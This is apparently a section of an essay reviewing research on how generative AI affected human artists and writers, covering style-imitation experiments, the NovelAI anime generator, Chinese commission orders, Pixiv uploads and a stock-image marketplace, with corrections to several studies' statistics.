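|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
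| Trained writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports more lopsided results for trained writers' judgments of quality, which favored the human 82.7 percent of the time before fine-tuning and AI 62 percent of the time after it. Three trained writers judged each pair, and those figures are about what a majority vote among three such judges would produce, so the two papers' results are consistent.

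The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors. Authors who had published many books were no easier to imitate than those who had published few. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would charge $25,000 for a novel of that length. The $81 doesn't include the considerable work of turning passages into a book.

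The human passages were imitations too, so Han Kang did not compete against the model trained on her work. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a talented young writer at sounding like someone else, but a short passage doesn't test plot or whether anyone would finish the book. In illustration, the nearest equivalent to these young writers is the artist who gets work by matching a game's or a publisher's established look. The result is bad news for that artist, especially since GPT-4o is now an old model. It is weaker evidence about whether readers would desert the original author, especially if they knew that a machine had written the alternative.

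Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages AI had written. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some doubted their own expertise. The writers wanted writing programmes to encourage exceptional and unique styles. That advice is odd, because the researchers had chosen the authors to be imitated for their distinctive voices.

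### Generators' default look

People who doubt the threat often point out that AI pictures look alike, and some evidence supports this. McCormack and colleagues examined about 536,000 pictures that Midjourney users had liked enough to enlarge in late 2023. A captioning program found a woman in 22 percent and a man in 16 percent, and the typical image was a close-up or medium shot of a young woman. They found that the pictures tended towards popular styles and an aesthetic "sameness", and concluded that the technology was probably not a serious threat to human art.

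Users' tastes account for part of that sameness. Three-quarters of the people in the sample entered fewer than 15 prompts, and many wanted Christmas cards or colouring books. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that about three-quarters of 10,000 sampled Midjourney prompts named no artist, leaving the look to the generator, while 10.8 percent named several in order to blend them. Developers also contribute. Elcott and Trombley argue that developers strip out individuality because bland, competent images sell, and that fear of copyright claims has led the large companies to limit imitation of named artists.

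This is both good and bad for working illustrators. The styles that generators converge on include fantasy, game art, comics and anime, genres that employ many illustrators. An artist with an unusual style is better off, unless someone fine-tunes a model on their work.

The illustrator David Palumbo relies on this difference. After finding his own name on a list of artists associated with Midjourney, he wrote on Muddy Colors that AI "produces averages". He says advertising agencies once employed people who could draw in any style, but clients now pay a premium for a distinct and memorable voice. He is probably right about what clients want, but the prose experiment suggests that AI output is average only by default. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the passages written from a prompt alone, but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also removed most of the clichés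 that trained readers disliked.

### Artists without one look

In *How AI Will Make Art Worse*, a June 2026 essay for Time, Brinkhof (2026) accepts that AI is more versatile than the camera and that artists will find it harder to do what AI can't. He thinks AI easily copies the look of Pixar or Studio Ghibli films but still can't reliably imitate animators such as Richard Williams and Satoshi Kon, who did not keep to one look. He therefore expects artists to reinvent themselves constantly and to make deliberately rough, unfinished work.

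He reports no test, but the first claim is plausible given the mechanism. If the pictures under one name have little in common, the name does little to help the network predict the picture beneath the noise. That would make the artist harder to imitate by name, but someone who wants the look of a single Kon film can still train an adaptation on frames from that film alone.

Roughness is a weaker defence. The Lange adaptation reproduced bad exposure and the edge of the film without anyone asking for them, because flaws that recur in the examples are part of the pattern the model learns. Constant reinvention would work better, but each new style takes months of unpaid work to develop. It also means giving up the consistent, recognisable style that, by Palumbo's account, gets an illustrator hired.

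## NovelAI: what happened when a model learned one style

Most illustrators work in a style they share with many others. Pokémon fan artists, for example, use roughly the same large eyes, clean outlines and bright colours as thousands of others who draw in the manner of Japanese comics and animation. In October 2022 an American company released NovelAI's image generator, which had learned this one style and drew it far better than its rivals did. For a few months it was the image generator most like the camera, because it took over one kind of picture and left most others alone. Two groups of researchers have used its release to measure what happened to artists. One found that buyers spent more on commissioned pictures, and the other found that artists published less.

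### The generator and the leak

NovelAI began in June 2021 as a subscription service that helps people write stories with a language model. Its owner, Anlatan, added an image generator on 3 October 2022, for $10 to $25 a month. Anlatan had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on anime pictures from Danbooru, a website where fans repost drawings, many of them from Twitter and the Japanese art site Pixiv, and label them with tags. The tags made good captions, and NovelAI's users write their prompts as similar lists, such as "masterpiece, magical girl, fantasy, caustic". NovelAI explained in a blog post that it also changed the model to give the image network the output of the text encoder's second-to-last layer, where Stable Diffusion uses the last.

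Danbooru's operators said they had nothing to do with NovelAI and did not condone it. Japanese artists were already uneasy because users of another service, Mimic, had uploaded other people's drawings for it to imitate. Mimic's owner had frozen the service within hours. Virginia Hilton, NovelAI's community manager, told Nieman Lab that she thought the outrage came from how accurately her company's program could imitate anime styles.

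On 6 October, three days after NovelAI's image generator launched, hackers broke into the company's server and released the model and its training code. The model had learned a whole genre's look from other people's drawings, and anyone with a suitable computer could now use it to make the same pictures for free. Eight weeks later the company, Anlatan, was still trying to get the files taken down. In a notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, Anlatan (2022) named one user's collection of files and 23 copies that other people had made of it, and complained that it had already caught the same user before.

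The generator was not quite limited to anime. NovelAI's help page *Image Generation* describes models for anime and for "furry" art, which shows animals with human traits. When a user asked at the launch whether it could make photorealistic people, a staff member posting as ainiwaffles suggested adding tags for realism and dramatic shadows. But people used it overwhelmingly for anime, and it was very popular with anime fans. By July 2025, 359,701 pictures on Pixiv carried a NovelAI tag, against 11,617 for Midjourney and 10,577 for DALL-E.

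### Character paintings on a Chinese commission site

Mihuashi is a Chinese website where a buyer posts a description of a picture with a price range, artists offer to draw it, and the buyer picks one. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) collected 197,068 orders posted there between January 2022 and February 2023 for *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*. They argue that the NovelAI leak was a sudden shock to Chinese artists because policy, language and payment barriers had until then kept people in China away from foreign image generators.

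They compared two of the site's categories before and after the leak. One was *tachie*, a full-body standing portrait of an anime character, which NovelAI draws well. The other was wallpapers, which they thought the leaked model could not draw elaborately enough to sell. Using difference-in-differences, they report that the average price of a character painting fell by 64 percent, the number of orders rose by 121 percent and total spending rose by 56 percent. Cheap orders for personal use accounted for most of the growth, and artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it. They conclude that artists should embrace AI instead of resisting it.

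Those percentages can't all be right. If the price falls to 0.36 of its old level and the number of orders rises to 2.21 times its old level, total spending falls by 20 percent, since 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80. The error arises because the regressions use logarithms, and Zhang and colleagues read each coefficient as a percentage change, which is nearly correct for small changes but badly wrong for large ones. The price coefficient of −0.643 means that the price was multiplied by e^(−0.643), or 0.526, which is a fall of 47 percent. The coefficients for price and orders do add up to the one for total spending, as they should (−0.643 + 1.21 = 0.567).

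| Character paintings, compared with wallpapers | Average price | Number of orders | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, all posted orders | −64% | +121% | +56% |
| Corrected, all posted orders | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Corrected, completed orders only | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Corrected, posted for personal use | −63% | about 19 times as many | about 7 times as much |
| Corrected, posted for commercial use | −9% | +48% | +34% |

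The corrected result is better news for artists than the published one. It implies a price elasticity of about 1.9 (1.21 divided by 0.643) for anime portraits in 2022. That is well above 1, as it was for Bessen's cotton cloth in its years of growth.

### How far to trust the rise in spending

The elasticity is less reliable than it looks, because the price here is an average over whatever people ordered that week. Suppose 100 buyers keep paying 1,000 yuan each, and 235 newcomers arrive who pay 325 yuan each. The average price falls by 47 percent and total spending rises by 76 percent, as in the corrected figures, though no one pays less than before. Established artists would do very well in that case. At the other extreme, the old buyers pay half as much and the artists make up for it by taking more work. The averages are consistent with both cases, though the modest change in commercial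 orders suggests that business clients, at least, kept paying nearly as much.

The prices are also only what buyers offered, not what they paid. The average posted budget ranged from about 840 to 2,240 yuan ($120 to $320), and Zhang and colleagues used the lower figure. Artists completed only about 35 percent of the orders. The result for completed orders is just as favourable, but it still uses the low end of the buyer's range.

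Wallpapers are an awkward comparison group. The paper's example of a wallpaper order is a background for a VTuber, a streamer who appears on screen as an animated character, so some wallpapers must have been anime pictures too. Wallpaper orders also seem to have fallen. Zhang and colleagues say that commercial orders for character paintings stayed relatively stable through the leak, but in their regression those orders grew by 48 percent compared with wallpapers. Both can be true only if wallpaper orders fell by about a third. Total spending on character paintings would then have risen by about 31 percent compared with its own past, and the rest of the 76 percent would come from the decline in wallpapers. The 76 percent figure is still right if wallpapers declined for ordinary seasonal reasons. But if buyers had started generating their own wallpapers, the method has counted wallpaper artists'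 losses as a gain for character painters.

The personal orders raise a further doubt. If they rose to nineteen times their earlier number, an increase of roughly 130 a week, buyers had been posting only about seven a week before the leak. That is very few for one of the most popular kinds of anime picture on China's leading commission site. Many new buyers could explain the increase, but so could a change in how the site asked buyers to mark an order as personal or commercial.

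The statistical test doesn't offer much reassurance either. Zhang and colleagues describe every effect as significant at the 1 percent level, but their main regression compares only two categories over 63 weeks, covering about 15,600 of the 197,068 orders. With two groups, their formula for the uncertainty gives a value of almost exactly zero, and the paper reports standard errors of about 0.000000000000002. The real uncertainty is about whether character paintings and wallpapers would have moved together without the leak. It is much larger, and it can't be calculated from two groups.

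I think the study is fair evidence that spending on commissioned anime portraits did not collapse in the first five months, and weaker evidence that it grew. The extra spending was also small, at about 56,700 yuan ($8,100) a week in posted budgets, shared among all the artists on the site who paint characters.

### Who did the work, and who stopped asking

On Mihuashi, artists who had registered before October 2022 completed 97.41 percent of the later orders and earned 97.96 percent of the money, so newcomers using AI had not taken over the commissions. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because buyers and artists settle a picture through rounds of comments and small changes, which the leaked model could not make. A newcomer could use the model to generate a handsome character within seconds, but could not then shorten the character's coat and keep the rest the same.

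But five months is a short time for newcomers to build a reputation, and registration dates do not show who used AI. An established artist could run the leaked model, repaint the hands and deliver the result. If many did, they were operating the machine, as the photographers did, and their income would depend on how much time it saved them. After the leak, the average order paid 53 percent of what it used to. An artist who still needed more than 53 percent of the old hours for each picture was earning less per hour, even if their total income rose.

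Order records also miss buyers who never post an order. MIT Media Lab's *Is the panic over AI art overblown?* describes a Chinese illustrator whose client wanted 65 sketches at 120 yuan ($17.70) each. The client liked the first one and paid for it immediately, but days later replaced him with an AI tool that made each picture for two cents. The client showed him the results, which the illustrator thought were "pretty good". He lost about 7,700 yuan of work. If that client later needs more sketches, it will not post an order on a commission site, so a researcher counting orders will see nothing unusual.

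### Free pictures on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest website for sharing anime and manga (Japanese comics) art, with more than 100 million registered accounts. Its pictures are free to view, and artists use them to attract followers, some of whom pay for a monthly subscription, buy a printed book or commission a picture. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) analysed every post from April 2021 to March 2023, including almost 10.5 million by people who were publishing on the site before NovelAI appeared. Crowding out means that people produce less because machine-made products have arrived.

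They compared illustrators with comic artists. A comic has to show the same character in panel after panel, which image generators did badly in 2022, so people used AI much less for comics than for illustrations. In November 2022, about 22 percent of the new illustrations and 4 percent of the new comics were made with AI. The site asks users to label AI pictures and runs a detection program to catch those who don't.

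Before the launch, illustrators and comic artists had been posting at similar rates relative to their past. Afterward, illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent fewer pictures than the comparison with comic artists would predict. The average illustrator posted about 1.56 pictures a month, so this is roughly one missing picture every six months. The most active illustrators cut back most, with uploads falling about 15 percent among the top 1 percent, who had averaged more than a dozen pictures a month. The less active half posted 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped beginners with sketches and details. Earlier studies had found falls of 21 to 38 percent, but they looked at popular or especially productive artists, who are not typical.

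The fall was larger among commercial illustrators, the 2.3 percent who put links to shops or subscription pages in most of their posts. They uploaded 14.3 percent fewer pictures, against 9.4 percent for the others. This could be the most worrying result in the study, since these illustrators are trying to earn money, but it depends on the comparison group. Each percentage compares illustrators with comic artists of the same kind, and commercial comic artists were posting about 12 percent more than other comic artists after the launch. Measured against those other comic artists, commercial illustrators posted only about 4 percent less. The 14.3 percent figure therefore relies on the assumption that, without NovelAI, commercial illustrators' posting would have risen as much as commercial comic artists' did. That may be true, but comic artists may also have had their own reason to advertise.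 Kim and colleagues note that in August 2022 the big Tokyo fair for self-published comics held its first summer event since the pandemic, and think it led comic artists to upload more that month.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier study of the same site, found milder effects. The number of new creators of human-made pictures fell about 4 percent, from 69,326 in the first months of 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023, while the number of established users active each month stayed stable. These results are compatible with the larger study, because an artist who posts three pictures instead of four still counts as active. But the earlier study has no comparison group, so the fall could easily have come from people spending less time at home after the pandemic.

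### Newcomers with machines

The study found that only 0.49 percent of established illustrators and 0.27 percent of comic artists adopted the new tool, meaning that AI made most of what they posted after the launch. This definition misses artists who used AI for a sketch or a background and then drew the picture themselves.

Illustrators who joined Pixiv after the launch posted about 90 percent of the AI pictures. There were only 23,145 newcomers who mainly used AI, compared with some 675,000 established illustrators, but each posted about 15 pictures a month, ten times the normal rate. Unlike the miniaturists who took up photography or hand-colouring, the established artists on Pixiv mostly did not take up AI. Few of the AI newcomers seemed to be trying to make money from it, since only 1.75 percent linked to a shop or subscription page in most of their posts, a smaller share than among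 the illustrators they were competing with.

NovelAI drew attention away from human-made illustrations on Pixiv. Pixiv's users can bookmark a picture to save it to their own collection, and the site records the date. Kim and colleagues used these dates to find that after the launch, each human-made illustration received between 28.5 and 32.4 percent fewer new bookmarks, relative to comics. Bookmarks don't earn illustrators money directly, but illustrators need an audience before anybody subscribes.

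If viewers save a fixed number of bookmarks, and AI pictures make up 22 percent of the total and are just as popular as the rest, each human-made picture would lose 22 percent of its bookmarks. The measured loss was larger. Viewers may have grown tired of searching through AI pictures and saved fewer pictures of any kind. Or some may have switched to comics, which would raise the comparison group's bookmarks and exaggerate the loss. In either case, viewers treated the AI pictures as a fairly close substitute. In their first three months, AI illustrations by established users collected about 63 bookmarks a month and human-made ones about 75.

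The damage was greatest where AI pictures were most common. For each of 56 game, comic and animation franchises, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A franchise with 1,000 pictures a month before the launch and 500 AI pictures a month after it would score 0.5. The video game *Genshin Impact* had the highest score, and the comic *Gintama* was close to zero. The results imply that a franchise scoring 0.5 lost about 45 percent more of its bookmarks per picture, and about 7 percent more of its uploads, than a franchise that AI users ignored. The link with bookmarks is clear, but the link with uploads is weak enough that chance could produce it about one time in thirteen.

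This is better evidence of competition than the overall averages, because a general fear of AI or dislike of the companies would presumably affect fans of every franchise. It isn't proof, because AI users were drawn to franchises with many pictures to train on, and those franchises may have been changing in other ways.

### Two attempts to get out of the way

The Pixiv records contain two signs that illustrators tried to move to less crowded subjects, both among the 15 percent whose usual subjects had attracted the most AI pictures.

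They changed their tags, the labels such as "black hair" or "school uniform" that viewers search by. Before the launch, about a fifth of the tags these illustrators used were ones that AI users would later favour most. Afterwards that share fell by about 2 percentage points, while it rose among the other illustrators. But an illustrator can drop the tag "black hair" and go on drawing black hair, and Kim and colleagues could not collect the pictures themselves, so they can't tell whether anyone drew differently. Changing only the tags might still make sense if it keeps a drawing out of search results swamped by AI pictures.

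The more exposed illustrators also spread their work over more franchises. An artist who had drawn only Pokémon might add pictures from the ninja comic *Naruto*, hoping that AI users would not crowd both. Their average number of franchises per month rose by 0.06 compared with less exposed illustrators, or roughly one extra franchise for every seventeen illustrators.

These are small attempts to escape competition from the machine. But unlike a miniaturist who turned to large portraits, the Pixiv illustrators were moving to work that the machine could also do well, though its users had not yet taken it up. The model could draw *Naruto*, for example. If enough people became interested in a less crowded subject to make it worth an illustrator's while, the model's users would move into it too.

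### Orders and posts

The two studies cover the same style and nearly the same months, and they appear to contradict each other. Both may be right. An illustrator with three times as many commissions has less time for free drawings, so uploads could fall because business was good. But being busy doesn't explain why each picture that illustrators did upload got nearly a third fewer bookmarks. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't see what anyone earned, because artists sell through several websites.

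A better explanation is that the customers wanted different things. Someone browsing Pixiv for pictures of a *Genshin Impact* character will be happy with any good one, and a generator can supply thousands. Someone who orders a portrait often wants a particular character that nobody has drawn before. Sixth Tone's *Keep Drawing Your 0.5-Yuan Masterpieces, Kid*, a 2026 essay about a Chinese commission app on which children sell drawings, says the most popular type of order is a picture of a character the buyer invented. The buyer explains the character's looks, personality and history, and the artist draws and revises until the picture is right. AI pictures were therefore good substitutes for free pictures, but poor substitutes for commissions while the models left out half of what a buyer asked for.

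Website owners also protected paid work, at least in Japan. In October 2022, pixiv (2022), the company that runs Pixiv, announced labels, a search filter and separate rankings for AI pictures but kept the site open to them. In November the company set rules for AI work in paid requests, where it saw a strong possibility of misunderstandings (pixiv, 2022). Morrissy (2022), in *Japanese Art Commission Platform Skeb Bans AI Art*, reports that Skeb, a commission site, went further in December and banned even illustrations that AI had only partly made. Staff checked submissions by eye and encouraged artists to hand in Photoshop files, which can preserve a drawing's separate layers. Pineda (2023), in *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content*, reports that four more sites that sell artwork or subscriptions banned or restricted AI content over two days in May 2023, and that all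 four called the measure temporary.

So a ban, as well as the model's weakness, kept AI sellers away from some paying customers. Such rules last only as long as people can tell who broke them. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) reports that online commission communities now settle accusations of AI use by having the accused artist draw live. They would not need this test if they could tell from the picture.

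Both studies also end within six months of the launch, so neither could have detected a later loss of paid work. Many illustrators find paying customers through their free pictures. An illustrator who lost a third of their bookmarks in late 2022 might well have kept every existing client, then found fewer new ones a year or two later.

### Comics and the same guitar twice

Judging by the evidence from Pixiv, the illustrators who advised one another in 2022 to move into comics were right at the time. In the NovelAI case, comics are the closest equivalent to the way out that painters are supposed to have found after the camera arrived. The question is what kept image generators out of comics, and for how long.

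To illustrate the difficulty, Kim and colleagues prompted NovelAI twice for the same anime character in a business suit, playing a guitar. Both pictures are fine by themselves, but the guitar's strap and electronics differ, and so do the shirt's colour and buttons. Each picture starts from new random static, so details the prompt doesn't specify can change. Reusing the same static only reproduces the same picture, which doesn't help a comic artist who needs to show the same guitar from behind.

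The chance that every panel matches falls quickly as a comic gets longer. If each new panel has a 90 percent chance of matching the first in every visible detail, all six panels on a page will match 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and all 120 panels of a story will match about four times in a million. But someone who makes each panel separately and discards those that don't match needs only about 1.1 attempts per panel, or ten if the chance of a match is 10 percent. That is cheap at a few cents a picture, though they have to check the panels patiently. Keeping panels consistent in 2022 was therefore tedious but possible, and people had already done it for 4 percent of the new comics on Pixiv.

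Developers have since automated most of the chore. Current generators accept pictures as well as words, so a user can show the model the character instead of describing it again for every panel. *Manga2Animate* (October 2026) describes a system that uses this method to turn printed manga into animation. The open image model FLUX.2-dev could not reliably draw a good storyboard of several panels in one attempt, so the system gives it reference pictures of the characters and has it draw several versions of each panel. A second model then scores each version from 0 to 4 on criteria such as whether the character still looks like the same person, and the system keeps the best.

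*MangaFlow* (May 2026) presents a program that turns a written story into manga pages, and a test for such programs. The test supplies a story, a number of pages, and the number and arrangement of panels, then scores the full sequence of pages for layout and consistency. In 2022 it was hard to generate the same shirt twice, but by 2026 researchers were working on page composition and lettering, which are also parts of a comic artist's job.

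Comic artists' protection was mostly technical, and much of it has gone. They still have to invent a story, decide what each panel should leave out and keep readers coming back for the next chapter, so a generator that draws perfectly consistent panels would do only part of their work. But that part is the slowest, and it is the one an illustrator who moved to comics in 2022 would have been best at.

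This also makes the Pixiv study a weaker guide to the present, because comic artists could serve as the comparison group only while AI had barely affected them. If AI were now crowding out comics as much as illustrations, the same comparison would show no effect.

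## A stock-image marketplace that admitted AI pictures

Stock-image sites license ready-made pictures to people who need one quickly, such as a journalist who wants a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article about petrol prices. On a site that admits AI pictures, we can see what happens when customers find human-made and AI-made pictures side by side, at the same price, and pay for the one they prefer. We can't see this on Pixiv, where pictures are free, or on Mihuashi, where a buyer orders from a particular artist.

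Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest of these sites, which they do not name. It offers almost half a billion pictures and videos. Customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of them, every picture costs the same, and the seller gets 33 percent of the price. On a $30 plan for ten pictures, the seller earns about $1 for each one a customer uses.

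In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI pictures, and it began doing so about six months later under two rules. Sellers had to label any picture made even partly with AI, and the site suspended those it caught lying. Sellers also could not use AI for pictures that showed real brands or illustrated the news, mainly because of copyright worries. The second rule gave Goldberg and Lam a part of the same marketplace where AI pictures were banned.

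### Buyers who have to search

Before analyzing the sales records, Goldberg and Lam built a small model of how such a marketplace might respond to AI pictures. Each potential seller chooses whether to make a picture by hand, make one with AI or stay out, depending on the cost and the chance of a sale. The model assumes that people who work cheaply by hand find AI expensive to use, and vice versa. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves little room for skilled photographers who do well by using AI themselves.

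Buyers decide whether the site is worth searching, and more of them search it when the collection is larger and when its pictures are more likely to suit them. Each buyer who searches sees one random picture and buys it if it suits them.

Suppose a site has 1,000 possible buyers and 300 human-made pictures, and each picture would suit a quarter of the buyers. The number of buyers who search the site is 1,000 times the average chance that a picture suits a buyer, plus 20 for every 100 pictures on the site. That makes 250 + 60 = 310 people searching, who buy about 78 pictures. Then AI sellers add 300 pictures.

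| Share of buyers an AI picture would suit | Buyers who search | Total sales | Sales of human-made pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI pictures on the site | 310 | 78 | 78 |
| 5% | 270 | 41 | 34 |
| 25% | 370 | 93 | 46 |
| 45% | 470 | 165 | 59 |

When AI pictures suit few people, they clutter the search results, buyers give up on the site, and total sales fall by almost half. Goldberg and Lam call this congestion. When AI pictures are as good as the others, total sales rise by a fifth, but human sellers' sales fall by 40 percent because twice as many pictures compete for only slightly more buyers.

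In this example, human sellers lose least when AI pictures are best, because good pictures attract buyers who may then land on a human-made one. This assumes each buyer looks at only one picture. Real customers scroll through hundreds of thumbnails and can pick the best, so very good AI pictures would probably hurt human sellers more than they do in the example.

### What happened to sales

Goldberg and Lam treated each search term, such as "road rage" or "tennis ball", as a separate market. They collected 1,841 terms, covering nearly 3.3 million pictures by about 62,000 sellers. Of these, 395 were brand names such as Starbucks and Chanel, for which the site's rule barred AI pictures. They compared the ordinary terms with the brand names month by month, using difference-in-differences.

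A May 2026 talk summary in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026) gives revised estimates. The middle column below converts the 2025 regression coefficients into percentages.

| After AI pictures went on sale | 2025 summary | Calculated from the 2025 regressions | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new pictures | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New pictures made without AI | about 800 fewer a month | −20% | −15% |
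| All active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers of pictures made without AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | a substantial fall | −32% | −28% |
| Estimated quality of new pictures | +2% | +1% | +10% |
| Variety of new pictures | +28% to +35% | +6% | no figure |

The 78 percent figure seems to come from reading a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage, the same mistake Zhang and colleagues made with the Chinese commission orders. The coefficient is 0.786, which means that the number of pictures was multiplied by 2.19, an increase of 119 percent. Goldberg and Lam's counts fit the larger figure. They report about 4,900 extra pictures a month and about 800 fewer made without AI. If those are changes of 119 and 20 percent, both imply a starting level of about 4,100 a month. They also report about 940 extra sellers a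 month and 230 fewer working without AI. The percentages are safer to use than the counts, because Goldberg and Lam's averages for each search term imply far more than 4,100 new pictures a month in the whole sample.

Sales of human-made pictures fell by 32 percent, while the number of people selling them fell by 22 percent. So the remaining sellers sold about 12 percent less each, and because prices were fixed, they could make up the difference only by producing more.

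The loss to human sellers is better established than the growth of the market. Goldberg and Lam knew whether a picture had ever sold but not when or how often, so they assumed that each sold once, in its first month. If they spread the sales over the following months, total sales rise by 13 percent rather than 48, while sales of human-made pictures fall by 34 percent. Matching search terms differently gives a 26 percent rise and a 38 percent fall.

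Even the growth in sales may not have brought in more money, because subscribers pay for a set number of pictures and some may just have used more of what they had already paid for. The price of a picture did not change, so the growth did not come from falling prices, as it did for cotton cloth in Bessen's history. Sales apparently grew because customers found more pictures that suited them.

The comparison with brand names has its own problems. The two markets were quite different before the change, when customers bought 82 percent of new brand pictures and 24 percent of the others, although output and sales had moved in similar ways. Sellers could also switch between them. If each side normally gets 100 new pictures a month, and sellers make ten pictures of coffee-shop fronts instead of tennis balls, the ordinary side falls to 90 and the brand side rises to 110. The measured loss would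 be 20, although only ten pictures had moved.

Goldberg and Lam tried to limit this by giving more weight to brand names whose pictures least resembled the ordinary ones. The estimated fall in human-made pictures then shrank from 20 to 13 percent. The matching table for sales has mislabelled columns, but the fall in human sales appears to be about 15 percent, half the main estimate. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from sellers moving to work that the site had closed to AI.

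### Sellers who left before the machine arrived

The number of people selling human-made pictures under ordinary search terms fell by 16 percent in the six months between the announcement and the arrival of AI pictures, and eventually by 22 percent. There were hardly any AI pictures on the site in those six months, so the sellers who left then can't have been losing customers to them. Some may have left in protest, and others may have expected the competition and turned to something else. Goldberg and Lam found no forum posts about quitting, though one seller asked "how can we compete?" with people who could generate hundreds of pictures.

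Sales of human-made pictures fell by 13 percent in those six months and by 32 percent afterwards. The later drop is the better evidence that customers treated AI pictures as substitutes. American courts also consider substitution when they decide whether copying is fair use.

Goldberg thinks competition mostly removed weaker sellers. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," he told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, a Stanford article about the study. His evidence comes from a program trained on sales from before the marketplace admitted AI pictures to predict which pictures would sell. By that measure human-made pictures improved, but only by about 0.2 percent in the 2025 regressions.

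Another result in the paper counts against him. Goldberg and Lam measured how concentrated sales were among sellers, on a scale where ten equal sellers score 1,000 and a monopolist scores 10,000. For human-made pictures, the score rose by 539 from an average of about 1,400, roughly the change from seven equal sellers to five. They infer that some of the people who left had held a significant share of the market. Some of those counted as leaving may have stayed and switched to AI, because the count includes anyone who stopped uploading pictures made without it.

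Photographers on another site had withdrawn their work even earlier. In the summer of 2020, the free stock-photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its users' pictures for training AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was included with others whose work was not. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Afterwards, the affected photographers uploaded about 40 percent fewer pictures and were more likely to leave the site, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the university where one of the researchers works.

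They did this two years before Stable Diffusion, when no generator was taking customers from photographers, so they were probably reacting to the use of their pictures rather than to competition from generated images. The reaction grew after August 2022 and was stronger among professionals and people with more pictures in the release. But Peukert and colleagues did not ask anyone why they stopped.

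Artists could try to slow the imitation of new styles by keeping their work away from AI developers. The Unsplash photographers didn't really do this. They avoided one site but posted as much on Instagram as before. Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new pictures on Unsplash by only about 4 percent. Withholding work is hard for artists who need customers, because they have to show it somewhere and imitators can find it there.

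The affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service whose terms forbid AI training. Joining meant changing markets rather than changing the kind of picture they made. It gave them some control over how their own pictures were used, but did not protect them from a generator that had learned to draw sunsets from other people's pictures.

### Small subjects and pictures of people

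Image generators can weaken the protection that illustrators and photographers are often told a narrow speciality will give them. Without a generator, a photographer who spends $300 staging a road-rage scene and sells licences at $1 each needs 300 customers to break even, so few people bother, and anyone who does has little competition. A generator brings the cost close to zero, so even a subject with ten customers a year becomes worth serving.

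Goldberg and Lam's regressions do not support the claim in their introduction that production in niche markets tipped "almost completely" to AI. If it held, it would be the study's most worrying result for anyone relying on a speciality. They called a search term small if it had 374 pictures or fewer before the change. The table converts their separate estimates for small terms, large terms, and terms that mainly return pictures of people.

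| Change after AI pictures went on sale | Small search terms | Large search terms | Pictures of people | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new pictures | +163% | +85% | +145% | +87% |
| New pictures made without AI | −13% | −25% | −17% | −23% |
| Sellers of pictures made without AI | −18% | −25% | −20% | −24% |
| Total sales | +63% | +35% | +59% | +33% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | −23% | −38% | −32% | −31% |

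AI sellers entered the small subjects faster. By these estimates, they supplied about two-thirds of the new pictures there, compared with about three-fifths in the large subjects. Human sellers in small subjects still lost a smaller share of their sales than those in large ones, probably because many of the AI pictures went to customers who had previously found nothing suitable.

By one measure, though, small subjects did worse than large ones. The share of new human-made pictures that found a buyer fell by 7 percentage points in small subjects and 4 in large ones. People kept adding pictures to the small subjects, so each picture was less likely to sell. On balance, being in a small subject reduced the loss but did not keep AI out.

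The revised study adds that human sellers responded to AI by "differentiating into niches", while the AI pictures clustered together. Sellers seem to have followed the usual advice to find a niche, much as the Pixiv illustrators in Kim and colleagues' study spread their work over more franchises. The clustering undermines the earlier finding on variety. In 2025 Goldberg told Waikar that the AI pictures were not just copies of one another, but according to the revision, their similarity may limit their value to customers.

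In this study, a niche is only a subject that people search for. Customers of a stock site rarely look for a particular artist, so we can learn little from the results about an illustrator like Palumbo, who sells a distinct voice.

It seemed that pictures of people might be protected from AI competition for a legal reason. The site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in a picture, and a generated face might resemble a real person who hasn't signed one. Goldberg and Lam found that fewer human sellers left the markets for pictures of people, and suggest that releases helped human-made and AI-generated pictures coexist.

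Photographing people offered little protection, if any. AI pictures of people multiplied faster than AI pictures of other subjects, perhaps because a generator saves the cost of hiring models. Photographers kept making pictures of people, but sales of human-made pictures fell by about as much for people as for other subjects.

### After the study

The site sold generic commercial pictures, such as smiling businessmen and tennis balls, whose buyers have little reason to care who made them. It is therefore a good place to look for buyers replacing human work with AI pictures, but a poor guide to commissioned illustration. Fixed prices limited the damage by preventing AI sellers from undercutting human sellers, but also prevented human sellers from charging more for real photographs. The data end by mid-2024, so they don't cover later generators.

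Something similar has since happened to books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and found that revenue per selling book fell in most genres as AI-written titles multiplied, although those titles made up a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue.

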